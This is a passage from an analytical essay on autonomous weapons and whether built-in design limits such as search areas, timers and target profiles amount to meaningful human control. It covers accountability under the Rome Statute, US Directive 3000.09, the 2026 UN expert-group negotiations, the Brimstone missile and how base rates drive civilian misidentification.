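Heller thinks critics compare autonomous weapons with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps fear and anger in check. Orwell may have chosen not to shoot an enemy soldier who was holding up his trousers as he ran, but Heller thinks compassion does little for compliance with the law, and that stress and anger do much more harm than compassion does good.

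His evidence comes mostly from psychology. In one experiment, trained naval officers monitored approaching aircraft in six simulated 18-minute scenarios and judged the threat they posed. The officers gave more weight to information that supported their conclusions and failed to allow for unreliable sources. Experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees. People who supervise machines may also trust them too much or too little, and they find it hard to stay alert while waiting for something to happen.

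Heller would therefore replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". Before the mission, when they are calmer and have time to deliberate and consult one another, people would choose a lawful target or class of targets and make sure that the weapon could do the job at least as well as soldiers. This is a serious argument for design limits, but it doesn't support the strong reading. Heller thinks a live supervisor would often make matters worse, and he doesn't claim that limits supervise a weapon.

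Deciding early also has a drawback that Heller tends to understate in his comparison. The planner has plenty of time but doesn't know what will be in the square, while the soldier on the spot knows more but has only seconds to decide. Which of them decides better probably depends on how much can change between the plan and the attack, so Heller's case is strongest for short missions in empty places.

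Schwarz and Renic attack Heller's evidence about machines. Heller based his optimism about machine vision partly on a company's claim of 94.78% accuracy in object recognition. He also cited a product that could reportedly identify weapons with nearly 95% certainty as evidence that machines can tell real guns from fake ones. That figure came from a promotional video, and the product was meant to find concealed weapons in places like shopping malls and hotels. Neither figure is good evidence of how a system would perform on a muddy road under fire, where the enemy is trying to fool the camera. Heller uses psychology experiments to judge how real soldiers perform, so he should compare them with real weapons.

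Heller accuses his opponents of taking it on faith that being killed by a machine is wrong whatever the consequences. Schwarz and Renic say the same of Heller's insistence that autonomous weapons will one day behave better than people. Good trials could show whether Heller's prediction is right, at least for a particular weapon and task, but no trial could show whether a moral agent ought to be present when someone dies.

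### Who the supervisor would be

If limits are a form of supervision, someone must be supervising by means of them. In a large force the obvious candidates are different people, and each of them may know something that the others do not:

| Person | What they did | What they might not know |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | Set how close a match triggers the dive | Where anyone would use the drone |
| Data labeller | Marked training pictures as "carrier" or "other" | That the pictures would train a weapon |
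| Tester | Measured how often the drone confuses vehicles | Which vehicles use the roads in the square |
| Commander | Approved the mission | How the drone performed in tests |
| Operator | Entered the settings and launched | Why the commander chose this square |

Suppose the tester knew that the drone tended to mistake muddy ambulances for carriers, and the commander knew there was a field hospital nearby. Either would have stopped the mission had they known both facts. Nobody knew both, so the mission went ahead, and the drone hit an ambulance while staying within every limit. It would be odd to say that five people supervised this attack when none of them understood the danger.

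Good procedures can reduce the problem, for example by having the tester write a warning for the commander to read. But such a warning depends on somebody foreseeing which pieces of information will matter together. A person watching the road can see that a vehicle is an ambulance without knowing the test results.

### Knowledge and intent

Because knowledge is spread among different people, it is also hard to convict anyone. Amoroso and Tamburrini expect the people involved to cite their own limited role, the system's complexity and its unpredictable behaviour. In some cases they may all be right. Critics call this an accountability gap, in which the weapon does something that would be a war crime if a person had done it deliberately, but no person is guilty.

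Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, shows how this can happen. As reproduced in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, it requires "intent and knowledge" for criminal responsibility unless the treaty provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". According to a commentary from the Case Matrix Network, this standard excludes recklessness and gross negligence.

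The commander in the example meant to destroy a personnel carrier. If she had read the test report, she would have known that the drone might hit an ambulance, but not that it would. The tester also knew only that it might.

Suppose the drone mistakes one marked ambulance in 50 for a carrier. Anyone who launches it can honestly expect that it won't make that mistake this time. But over 200 encounters with ambulances, if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 98%. The people who buy and field the drone in large numbers can therefore be almost certain that it will hit an ambulance some day. A court might not accept that near-certainty as awareness that one particular attack will do so.

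Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, applies the point to jammed drones. Once a drone loses contact, people can be liable only for what they did before launch, when they chose "a target category, not a victim", as he writes of a Russian strike that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. He reads Article 30 as requiring intent tied to a specific attack. That may go too far, since a person who launches a weapon to kill civilians intends their deaths even if she doesn't know who they will be. But he is probably right that a commander whose weapon kills in an unforeseeable way, out of everyone's sight, is unlikely to face prosecution.

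Heller accepts that there will be gaps of this kind but denies that they are special. A soldier who attacks a Red Cross ambulance because he honestly mistakes it for a tank has not committed a war crime either. Heller thinks the important question is whether autonomous weapons cause more of these blameless disasters than soldiers do. He also thinks that having many people involved can help prosecutors, because one of them may have known enough. He imagines a weapon that kills policemen because it misclassifies their uniforms as military. The officer who activated it did not know this could happen, but the programmer did, so prosecutors could charge the programmer with aiding and abetting.

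The comparison with the honest soldier shows that a gap alone can't justify a ban, but the example of the programmer is less convincing. He knew that the weapon could confuse the uniforms, and Heller himself calls it recklessness to know that a crime *could* result. Heller notes that customary international law sometimes accepts recklessness, but the Rome Statute generally doesn't.

### Commanders and states

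Command responsibility, the rule that superiors answer for crimes they fail to prevent or punish, is another possible route to criminal liability. Human Rights Watch and IHRC doubt that it would work, because a commander can't punish a robot and, without meaningful control, can't prevent what it does. Heller answers that the relevant subordinates are the people who program and operate the weapon. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander can be liable for subordinates' crimes that he or she should have known about, a lower standard than Article 30 sets. In the case of Naser Orić, the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal held that prosecutors don't have to name the culprit and need only show that the culprit belonged to a group under the commander's control.

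This largely resolves cases in which someone is guilty and nobody can tell who, but not cases in which everyone lacked the necessary knowledge, because then no subordinate has committed a crime for the commander to answer for. Heller concedes this, but adds that pleading ignorance becomes much harder after the first accident. That creates an incentive to learn from mistakes, but only if people find out about them. He expects orders and programming to leave digital traces. Castellanos-Jankiewicz replies, in effect, that nobody can check what the drones detected on jammed missions, even afterwards. A drone that explodes on its target is also likely to destroy any record it was carrying.

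State responsibility remains in any case. A state can owe compensation for what its forces did even if no individual is guilty of a crime, so the victims' families might get money and an admission of fault. Shany and Shereshevsky don't address this subject themselves, but they cite work by Magdalena Pacholska that applies the principle to autonomous weapons. Schmitt's position that whoever deploys the weapon is responsible for it also still holds, as long as the fault lies in the decision to deploy. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also wants the companies that build such weapons to be liable, and he objects that the UN expert group's latest report gives them no responsibility.

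Human Rights Watch and IHRC suggest a different way to close the gap. If the law required meaningful human control, a commander would commit a crime by using a weapon without it, even if the weapon then did nothing unlawful. Prosecutors would have to prove only what she knew and intended at launch, which is much easier than proving what she knew about an attack she never saw. Governments that saw no need for live supervision could adapt the idea and make it a crime to launch an autonomous weapon with careless limits, so that someone would be held responsible for a badly chosen square even though nobody could have called the drone back.

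## Rules that accept built-in limits on conditions

A law against careless design limits would need a standard for judging them, and governments, military planners and researchers have proposed several. These proposals share the idea that a design limit can count as human control if it is tight, if somebody has tested whether the weapon stays within it, and if the person who sets it understands both the weapon and the place where it will operate. On this view, a drone might be acceptable over empty farmland but unacceptable over a suburb, even with the same software.

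This position is stricter than the claim that software control is always human control, but more permissive than a rule that a person must watch every attack. Its supporters disagree about whether good limits are a kind of supervision or a reason to do without it.

### Control before an attack and during one

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes control by design, which people build into a weapon before an engagement, from a "finger on the button", which is a person's ability to stop the weapon during one. Control by design requires a commander to have good grounds to trust that the weapon will behave reliably and predictably, even if she knows little about its inner workings. The button is a safeguard in case something goes wrong.

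The ability to override a weapon may offer very little protection. Firlej and Taeihagh imagine two weapons for which people set the initial targeting criteria. After that, nobody can override weapon A, like the drone. An operator can override weapon B but has very little time to do so. Firlej and Taeihagh ask whether a human really controls weapon B, and they found no specific US guidelines on how an operator should use such an override.

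They also quote a US delegation to the UN expert group, which complained that an operator who reflexively approves whatever the weapon recommends exercises little, if any, judgment. The delegation added that "judgment can be implemented through the use of automation". The complaint is hard to dispute, but showing that requiring an operator's approval doesn't guarantee judgment doesn't show that software supplies any. The delegation's second remark is probably best understood as McFarland's point about earlier human decisions.

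The same study's comparison with self-driving cars shows that control by design can mean two things. US transport officials wanted to stop assuming that a vehicle has a human driver, so for them good design meant a car that drives safely by itself. Under US weapons policy, designs should leave room for a commander's judgment. The drone has elements of both. The officer can apply what she knows about the area through the map and the menu of vehicle classes, but she has no say in how close a match triggers the dive, so that setting has to be right.

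### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy that defines autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Firlej and Taeihagh, who studied the original 2012 version, US officials avoided the word "control" because it might suggest that a weapon needs constant human input. The directive doesn't specify what level of judgment is appropriate.

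The directive is more definite about time. A weapon must complete its engagements in a time frame consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or seek more input from an operator. The 2023 version adds geographic area and other operational constraints to the time frame. Firlej and Taeihagh treat this clause as the directive's requirement for a finger on the button, which seems too generous because only the request for input involves a person. A weapon can also comply by stopping on its own, as the drone does when its 20 minutes run out. If an ambulance entered the square before then, the clause would not require the drone to stop or seek input.

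The directive also requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, realistic trials, and training and doctrine for the people who will use the weapon. Military lawyers review the weapon separately. They ask whether a treaty or customary rule forbids it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering by nature, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate in normal use. They can approve it with conditions, which may go into training and the rules of engagement. A reviewer could, for example, approve the drone only for areas with no field hospital nearby. That condition would protect an ambulance better than a shorter timer would, provided the officer received it and knew where the hospitals were.

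The 2023 version requires approval from three senior officials before formal development of most autonomous weapons, and from three again before fielding. Its exemptions include operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as the weapons engage objects rather than people. The drone would need the full review. The policy therefore doesn't ban weapons that nobody can supervise, but it exempts some supervised weapons from this review, which would make little sense if a search area and a timer already counted as supervision.

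These conditions have a large exception. The 2012 version let the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the requirements for testing and human control, though not the legal review, in cases of "urgent military operational need". It didn't define that phrase, and Firlej and Taeihagh warn that officials could interpret it broadly. The 2023 version also has a waiver for urgent need. A legal review is a weak safeguard on its own, because the lawyers rely heavily on test results to judge what the weapon will do. Urgent need is also most likely to arise in a war, when the weapon will face conditions nobody has had time to test it in.

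Even a full test programme may not provide enough evidence. US military studies cited by Firlej and Taeihagh found existing methods inadequate for software that learns.

### Certification in advance

Heller's phrase "meaningful human certification" also appears in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), a Technology and Society article by Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot. Cummings thinks "meaningful human control" is too vague to be useful. The term could describe someone launching the weapon from thousands of miles away, or someone watching a screen under such pressure that mistakes are likely.

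She compares two disasters. In 1994, US fighter pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two American Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but the controller who was talking to the fighters didn't know. One government investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident. In 1999, a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The planners had used faulty maps and didn't catch the mistake in their review.

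The pilots over Iraq had to identify a moving, unexpected target in a hurry, while planners usually have days or weeks to study a building. Cummings thinks autonomous weapons are suitable for fixed targets such as buildings. For these targets, she would have people make the decisive judgment during planning, when they decide what to attack and under what conditions.

Her proposed certification has two layers:

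- In the strategic layer, a senior decision-maker certifies that a target is legitimate and specifies the conditions under which it remains so.
- In the design layer, manufacturers and armed forces prove through rigorous tests that the weapon can identify and attack such targets better than people would in similar circumstances.

For moving or unexpected targets, Cummings wants the weapon to be significantly better than people, including at responding to new events. If a weapon ever met that standard, she thinks armed forces would be obliged to use it. She would also end US manufacturers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

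These conditions are much stricter than a reader might expect from someone who opposes a ban. The drone searches for moving vehicles, and in 2019 Cummings considered computer vision far too unreliable for that. Her main example of success, the Tomahawk cruise missile, attacks a building that planners have already chosen and mapped. Under the Pentagon's definitions, a weapon used this way is semi-autonomous, so we can learn little from its good record about weapons that find their own targets.

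The two disasters Cummings discusses also support different conclusions. Trained pilots attacked the wrong helicopters over Iraq, which is good evidence against assuming that a person on the scene will notice a mistake. The Belgrade bombing is evidence against trusting the planners, who had time, maps and a review process but still gave the bomb the embassy's coordinates. Cummings answers that accountability is at least clear in such cases. That is an advantage over the Iraq case, where 130 errors made it hard to assign, but it didn't protect the people in the embassy.

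### Limits on the weapon and on its surroundings

Certification concentrates on the target and the weapon. Experts from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross added the place where the weapon operates. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, start from the problem that something in the environment, and not the user, triggers each attack. They recommend a combination of three kinds of control, which would apply to the drone roughly as follows:

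| Kind of control | What the officer has | What she lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the weapon: targets, task, time, area, effects, deactivation | One vehicle class, one square, 20 minutes, one warhead and automatic disarming | A way to deactivate the drone early |
| Control of the environment | A choice of farmland where she expects few civilians | A way to keep civilians and ambulances out |
| Human–machine interaction: supervision and intervention | The settings she enters before launch | A live picture and an abort button |

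A square on a map restricts only the drone and doesn't stop an ambulance from driving in. The second row is easy to overlook because the square looks like control of the area. If soldiers closed the road with checkpoints for 20 minutes, the same square and software would be considerably safer, because less could change after launch. An attacking force usually can't close a road behind enemy lines, so controlling who enters an area is probably most useful for defending a base or a stretch of sea that other ships have left.

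Boulanin and colleagues think the law requires a user to have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects and to be able to limit them. They add that ethical concerns may call for more, especially where a weapon attacks people. They think the amount of each kind of control should depend on the circumstances, so they don't demand an abort button for every weapon. They partly agree with the officer, since they count her limits as control, but they put supervision in a different category and expect international rules to include some requirements for it. Under their scheme, good limits may justify less supervision but don't count as supervision.

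### "Directly or indirectly"

Governments have tried to turn similar ideas into a common text. In May 2025, the chair of the UN expert group asked whether people could exercise control more indirectly, for instance before a system selects and engages a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. By the group's last session, which ended in September 2026, his draft had human beings "exercise such control directly or indirectly", provided they determine, from the anticipated effects of the attack, that using the weapon will comply with the law. The debate appears in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript.

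The first half of this sentence makes a concession to design limits. Indirect control could include what the officer does when she draws the square, and a US proposal, as Pakistan's delegate recalled it, would have expressly mentioned measures that people take before use. The second half makes the concession conditional on somebody considering the particular attack and its likely effects, so an engineer's earlier work on the software isn't enough.

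Israel thought this condition asked for too much. Its delegate said that people can exercise judgment through system design, operational parameters, mission planning and activation decisions, without continuous supervision. He proposed that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, provided that the use of the weapons will comply with humanitarian law. His version differs by only a few words, but it no longer requires a person to make the determination. This brings it close to the middle reading, under which only the results matter.

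Pakistan thought the condition was too weak. By its delegate's reading, a state could meet it by deciding in good faith beforehand that an attack would be lawful, regardless of its ability to restrain the weapon afterwards. He distinguished the care people take from their capacity to act. An officer could be very careful before launching a weapon and still be unable to restrain it once it was launched.

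Norway made the best argument on this side. Its delegate accepted that a determination before activation can be enough, but not always, because of the duty of constant care in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. That duty can require people to reassess an attack when circumstances change. Norway supported something similar to Ireland's earlier proposal that people must keep the capacity to give effect to their judgment "throughout the operation of the system".

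Singapore objected that this would be impossible for air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Finland's delegate pointed out that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can call off the attack. She added that an autonomous weapon's own software could still abort the attack, though that may have the same weakness as the drone's red-cross rule.

Norway replied that people must be able to apply the outcome of a judgment to the weapon whenever the law requires that judgment, and that it wasn't asking for constant control. This seems right, and it suggests that a limit is tight enough if very little could happen between launch and impact that would require a new judgment. A missile with 30 seconds to fly over open sea might meet that test. The drone spends up to 20 minutes over a road that ambulances can use, so the officer would need a smaller square, a shorter search or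 a radio.

The Red Cross delegate took a position between the two sides, saying that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself, but that people must control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. The Red Cross, which wants strict new rules, therefore accepts that a person can have enough control without operating the weapon directly. Human Rights Watch wants control over individual attacks, but it also supported part of the draft. In its statement to the session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty called the draft's structure of prohibitions and regulations, with their emphasis on the human role, "a valuable framework".

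### A checklist or a menu

The draft listed practical measures, including most of the design limits from the 2025 rolling text and the ability to deactivate the weapon. The Red Cross delegate said all of them were necessary for every autonomous weapon, although the details would vary. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations, and Israel called them practical tools that states might use where appropriate. China was uneasy about the limits on duration and area because different battles might require different methods.

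This matters a great deal for the conditional position, which requires little if each user can choose the conditions. Even on the stricter interpretation, the list sets no numerical limits, such as a maximum area or time, which the Red Cross delegate noted as a point in its favour. Leaving them out makes agreement easier and avoids arbitrary figures, but the officer could then meet a requirement for some geographical limit by drawing her square around an entire province.

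Delegates also argued over whether to limit the number of attacks a weapon may make on its own. The chair had dropped the limit, which pleased Denmark, but Norway, Nigeria and the Red Cross wanted it back. Norway thought it was a practical way to keep a weapon in line with its commander's intent, because the weapon would need fresh authorisation after a certain number of engagements. The limit would make no difference to a drone with one warhead, but with a vehicle that carries 50 missiles, a person would have to decide whether the attacks should continue while there was still time to correct a mistake.

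Testing raised similar problems. According to another United Nations transcript from that week, Ukraine wanted simulations that reproduce the actual circumstances of use, while the United Kingdom suggested simulations only "when necessary", because other evidence might be good enough. Australia, France and Singapore wanted to require that weapons be "adequately" or "sufficiently" predictable. Such a qualifier is reasonable, since no weapon is perfectly predictable, but it leaves whoever approves the weapon to decide how much predictability is enough.

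States disagreed even about the order of the words. Israel preferred "control and human judgment" to the earlier "human judgment and control", because the earlier phrase could suggest ongoing human control over the weapon. Pakistan worried that without "human" before "control", people might conclude that a machine could control itself. The United Kingdom said that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls needed to comply with the law, which suggests that Pakistan's worry had some basis.

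The chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript for that day, he said the control paragraph had moved from number 36 to 35 and appealed to delegates to treat the neighbouring paragraph on context as a compromise. The group adopted its report the next day. A week later, he told a preparatory meeting that the agreed elements specify how people exercise control and human judgment, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia's delegate told the same meeting that human control was important but that states should decide on its specific forms and methods. Austria regretted that a few delegations had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute.

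### How much Türkiye's reading allows

Türkiye's statement about parameters that a person had authorised earlier, made hours before the adoption, concerned paragraph 36(d) of the nearly final text. That paragraph seems to derive from a measure in the earlier draft that would stop a weapon from changing its own mission settings unless a person made or authorised the change. If so, the statement is fairly modest, because a weapon that acts within its authorised settings hasn't changed them. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye's examples were navigation, which is fairly harmless, and self-protection, which may involve shooting.

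Türkiye's other reservations make the statement more permissive. Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgment create no legal standards beyond existing humanitarian law, and that the text's requirements apply to each state only to the extent of its own obligations. It also pointed out that it isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, which contains the article on which Norway bases its argument for reassessment. The United States isn't a party either. Both Türkiye and the United States may still have a similar duty under customary law, but Türkiye expressly declined to acknowledge that the text's formulations reflect settled custom.

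A government that takes this view could accept the whole text and still launch the officer's drone. It would have to argue that she authorised the settings, that she expected a lawful result, and that its own obligations did not require her to be able to change her mind. Türkiye agrees with Norway, Pakistan and most other speakers on the narrower point that the text doesn't require constant direct control.

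### What the Red Cross would add

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to narrow what people may leave to built-in limits. In August 2026 it supported the draft as a basis for treaty negotiations, but its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two additions. The first would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. The second would restrict all other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars.

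The second rule excludes objects that are lawful targets only because of how someone is using them. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. An operator who was right to program the bus as a target in the morning could be wrong by the afternoon. Tanks don't usually become civilian objects that quickly, so a limit that allows only tanks as targets is less likely to go out of date.

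A person's legal status can change even faster than that of an object such as a bus. A soldier becomes a protected person when he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, and the weapon would have to recognise this at once. The Red Cross finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which anti-personnel autonomous weapons would not create a significant risk of legal violations. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire these weapons.

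Both proposals share the Norwegian argument's idea that a decision made in advance is safest when the facts behind it are unlikely to change. The officer's drone would be allowed, because a personnel carrier is military by nature. But the rule restricts only what people may tell the weapon to look for, so an ambulance that resembles a carrier would still be at risk.

An earlier version of the UN text restricted targets to military objectives by nature, and the Red Cross asked for that restriction to be restored. Israel told the expert group that existing law is sufficient for any weapon with autonomous capabilities, while the Red Cross believes a treaty must go beyond existing law to be worth having. This disagreement is larger than the one about the word "indirectly".

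### The review conference

The treaty's parties met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the expert group's work. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported introducing binding rules relatively soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The treaty has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

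Under the compromise, the expert group will use its two extra years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. A binding protocol is still possible. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the compromise a "significant achievement". The Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty, pointing out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee resolution the month before.

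The new mandate is stronger than a mandate for more open-ended discussion because it requires the group to draft an instrument. But the parties still have to decide whether the measures in the text are obligations or suggestions, and any country that prefers suggestions can withhold its consent again in 2028.

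## Whether limits written in advance express what people intended

Even a binding list of measures would protect civilians only if people could express their intentions in a form a weapon can use. The officer intends something like "destroy enemy personnel carriers, but nothing the law protects". The drone stores coordinates, a time, a description of a vehicle and a few other numbers, which may express her intention poorly.

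### How people write a limit down

Military doctrine treats target selection as a process with several stages, in which people gradually narrow a pool of candidates, as Sari points out. Design limits continue that narrowing inside the weapon. The square rules out nearly every vehicle on Earth, and the target profile rules out most of what is left. For the drone, the common kinds of limit might look like this:

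| Limit | What the drone stores | What the officer probably means |
|---|---|---|
| Search area | Coordinates of four corners | The farmland where she expects no civilians |
| Time window | 20 minutes from launch | As long as her information is likely to stay true |
| Target profile | A description of size, shape and heat | Enemy personnel carriers |
| Confidence threshold | 0.9 | Only when there is no real doubt |
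| Number of attacks | One | No more force than the task needs |
| Abort condition | Break off if the camera detects a red cross | Not if the attack would be wrong |

The drone can measure the area, the time and the number of attacks. It can compare its position with the corners of the square and its clock with the time limit, and the officer can predict fairly well what these settings will do. But the settings also stand in for her judgment about who will be there. She chose the square because she believed it was empty, and the 20 minutes are her guess about how long it will stay that way. If a column of refugees enters the square after five minutes, her reason for choosing it no longer holds, even though the coordinates are still accurate.

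Image-recognition software usually gives each object a score, often between 0 and 1, for how closely it matches a class. The confidence threshold is the minimum score at which the drone will attack. Suppose the software gives 0.97 to a carrier in the open, 0.93 to a muddy armoured ambulance and 0.88 to a carrier half hidden under a tree. With a threshold of 0.9, the drone would attack the ambulance and spare the second carrier. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would spare the ambulance, but the drone would then miss more real carriers. No threshold would let it attack both carriers and spare the ambulance. The score measures how much an object resembles a carrier, which an armoured ambulance does, and not the probability that an attack would be lawful.

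Abort conditions are the hardest to write. The red-cross rule covers only one of the many things that could make an attack wrong.

### Brimstone over Libya and Afghanistan

Limits of this kind can work very well. Brimstone, the British missile with a "kill box", uses a small radar to find armoured vehicles by itself. *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006), a briefing by the weapons leader of an RAF squadron, lists the settings for a launch: the target's position, the points where the missile starts and stops searching, the point where it destroys itself, and the attack mode. In one mode, several missiles fly at a column of vehicles and each attacks a different one. In another, they spread out and search separate areas.

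Each setting has a clear purpose. Army Technology, a trade website, says the missile can delay its search until it has passed a given point, so that it can safely fly over friendly troops. It can also pick out armoured vehicles while ignoring cars and houses. In trials in 2005, according to Mulholland, 21 of 22 missiles hit. That is good evidence that the missile can hit a vehicle on a test range, but weaker evidence of what it would do if the box contained something unexpected.

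The RAF first fired a salvo of radar-guided Brimstones in combat in September 2011, near Sebha in Libya. According to the Ministry of Defence's *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya*, NATO had located a large concentration of the former regime's armoured vehicles. Aircraft fired about two dozen missiles, and observers saw seven or eight vehicles on fire. Defense Media Network's *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* gives the missile's range as 12 kilometres, which a supersonic missile covers in well under a minute. Little could change in that time, so telling the missiles to hit any armoured vehicle in a set area was almost the same as telling them to hit the vehicles NATO had located.

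The box expressed people's intention well partly because someone had already found the column, so they knew what was in the box. Because they had picked out a particular group of vehicles, this attack would probably count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions.

In Libya, "armoured vehicle" was a good description of the enemy, but no description of a vehicle would have worked in Afghanistan, for which the RAF had requested the laser-guided version of Brimstone. Brimstone's designers had massed formations of enemy armour in mind (FlightGlobal, 2008), and the insurgents had none. Defense Media Network explains that a school bus full of children looks much the same to the radar as a pickup truck full of insurgents. A sharper radar would have helped only a little, because farmers drive pickups too.

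FlightGlobal later reported that the new laser seeker gave the missile the required ability to positively identify targets. MBDA, the manufacturer, now recommends using laser and radar together against fast-moving targets in cluttered environments. The person aiming the laser indicates which target is intended, which the radar profile couldn't fully specify.

### What a sensor detects and what the law protects

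The law forbids attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, a rule that *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* attributes to Article 51 of Additional Protocol I. When a weapon works from a stored profile, it is disputed whether a whole class of targets can count as a "specific military objective" (SIPRI, 2023). Even if it can, the drone's sensor detects only vehicles of a certain shape, and the drone relies on those vehicles being military objectives.

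*Target profiles* (2019), a paper by the British non-profit organisation Article 36, compares the things that match a weapon's target profile with the things people intend to attack. Soldiers are the intended targets of an anti-personnel mine that responds to more than 10 kilograms, and they match its profile, but so do children, sheep and cars. An anti-vehicle mine that needs more than 150 kilograms has a narrower profile, but a school bus still matches it. An intended target can also fail to match the profile, as when camouflage hides a real carrier from the drone.

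The paper describes a trade-off between these errors. A very narrow profile may miss real targets, while a cruder one will match more of the wrong things, so people have to be stricter about where they use it. If a weapon responds to the heat of any vehicle engine, a commander who wants to destroy armoured vehicles has to know that civilian cars match too.

Better sensors can reduce some of these mismatches. A sharper camera might show the red cross under the mud. Other mismatches would remain with any camera, because the law depends on facts that don't change how an object looks. The bus in the Red Cross's example may look the same after the soldiers get off. A 2026 Red Cross position paper adds that the status of such objects depends on subtle contextual cues, which generalised profiles handle poorly.

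A personnel carrier is an easier case, because it is military by nature. But suppose its crew stop, climb out and raise their hands. The carrier still matches the profile, and may be easier to hit now that it isn't moving. The vehicle may well remain a lawful target, but it is unlawful to target the people surrendering beside it, and their presence affects whether the attack should go ahead. A profile such as "a warm box on tracks" doesn't cover whether soldiers are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

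When the targets are people, the profile provides even less basis for identifying them correctly. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) argues that detecting a firearm is not enough to make the person holding it a valid target, even when combined with data on clothing, gestures, height and location. Ramos's *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. A soldier has to infer which from the surroundings and the child's behavior.

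Ramos also shows that soldiers get this wrong. He led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm that the enemy was closing in, so he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The people who acted as his sensors were trained and fully understood what he intended. He still thinks AI should inform such decisions and not make them, but he suggests that software that flagged contradictions might have helped him.

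It is harder to judge how much of this gap will last. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) said that machines have "no understanding of meaning or context". That now seems too strong, because some models can describe a scene in words and could probably report that people are carrying stretchers towards a vehicle. A weapon with such a model on board could have much subtler abort conditions. But its camera couldn't show some of the relevant facts, for example that the two sides agreed a local truce an hour ago, or that a truck with a military number plate now belongs to a baker.

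### Ten military vehicles among a thousand

A good profile can still lead to many wrong attacks, because the result also depends on what else is in the area. Suppose an area holds 10 military vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones. Software that detects 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags only 1% of the civilian ones would flag about 10 of each.

On average it selects 9.5 military vehicles (95% of 10) and 10 civilian vehicles (1% of 1,000). Slightly more than half of the selected vehicles are therefore civilian. All of them are inside the area, within the time window and above the confidence threshold, so no limit has failed. The table repeats the calculation with a lower error rate and with different areas:

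| Military vehicles present | Civilian vehicles present | Civilian vehicles wrongly flagged | Military vehicles selected | Civilian vehicles selected | Civilian share of selections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 9.5 | 10 | 51% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5 | 1 | About 10% |
| 10 | 0 | 1% | 9.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1% | 0 | 10 | 100% |

Making the software ten times better cuts the civilian share from about half to about a tenth, which still means one civilian vehicle for every 9.5 military ones. Removing the civilian vehicles reduces the share further, without any improvement in the software. In the last row, the intelligence was wrong and the enemy had already left, so the same software selects only civilian vehicles.

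Limiting a drone to one attack reduces the damage but not the chance that an attack destroys a civilian vehicle. If a drone with one warhead meets the vehicles in the first row in random order and attacks the first match, that chance is still about 51%.

The officer can also work backwards from the share of civilian vehicles she will accept among those selected. If that share is 5% and the error rate is 1%, the area can hold no more than 50 civilian vehicles alongside its 10 military ones. She needs a rough count of the traffic as well as the test results to know whether she meets that standard.

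These figures are averages, which can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 civilian vehicles are armoured ambulances, and that the software mistakes half of them for carriers but never misidentifies a car or a tractor. The error rate is still 1%, because the software wrongly flags 10 of the 1,000 vehicles, but all 10 are ambulances, and an officer who knew only the overall rate would not know that.

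### When nobody writes the rule

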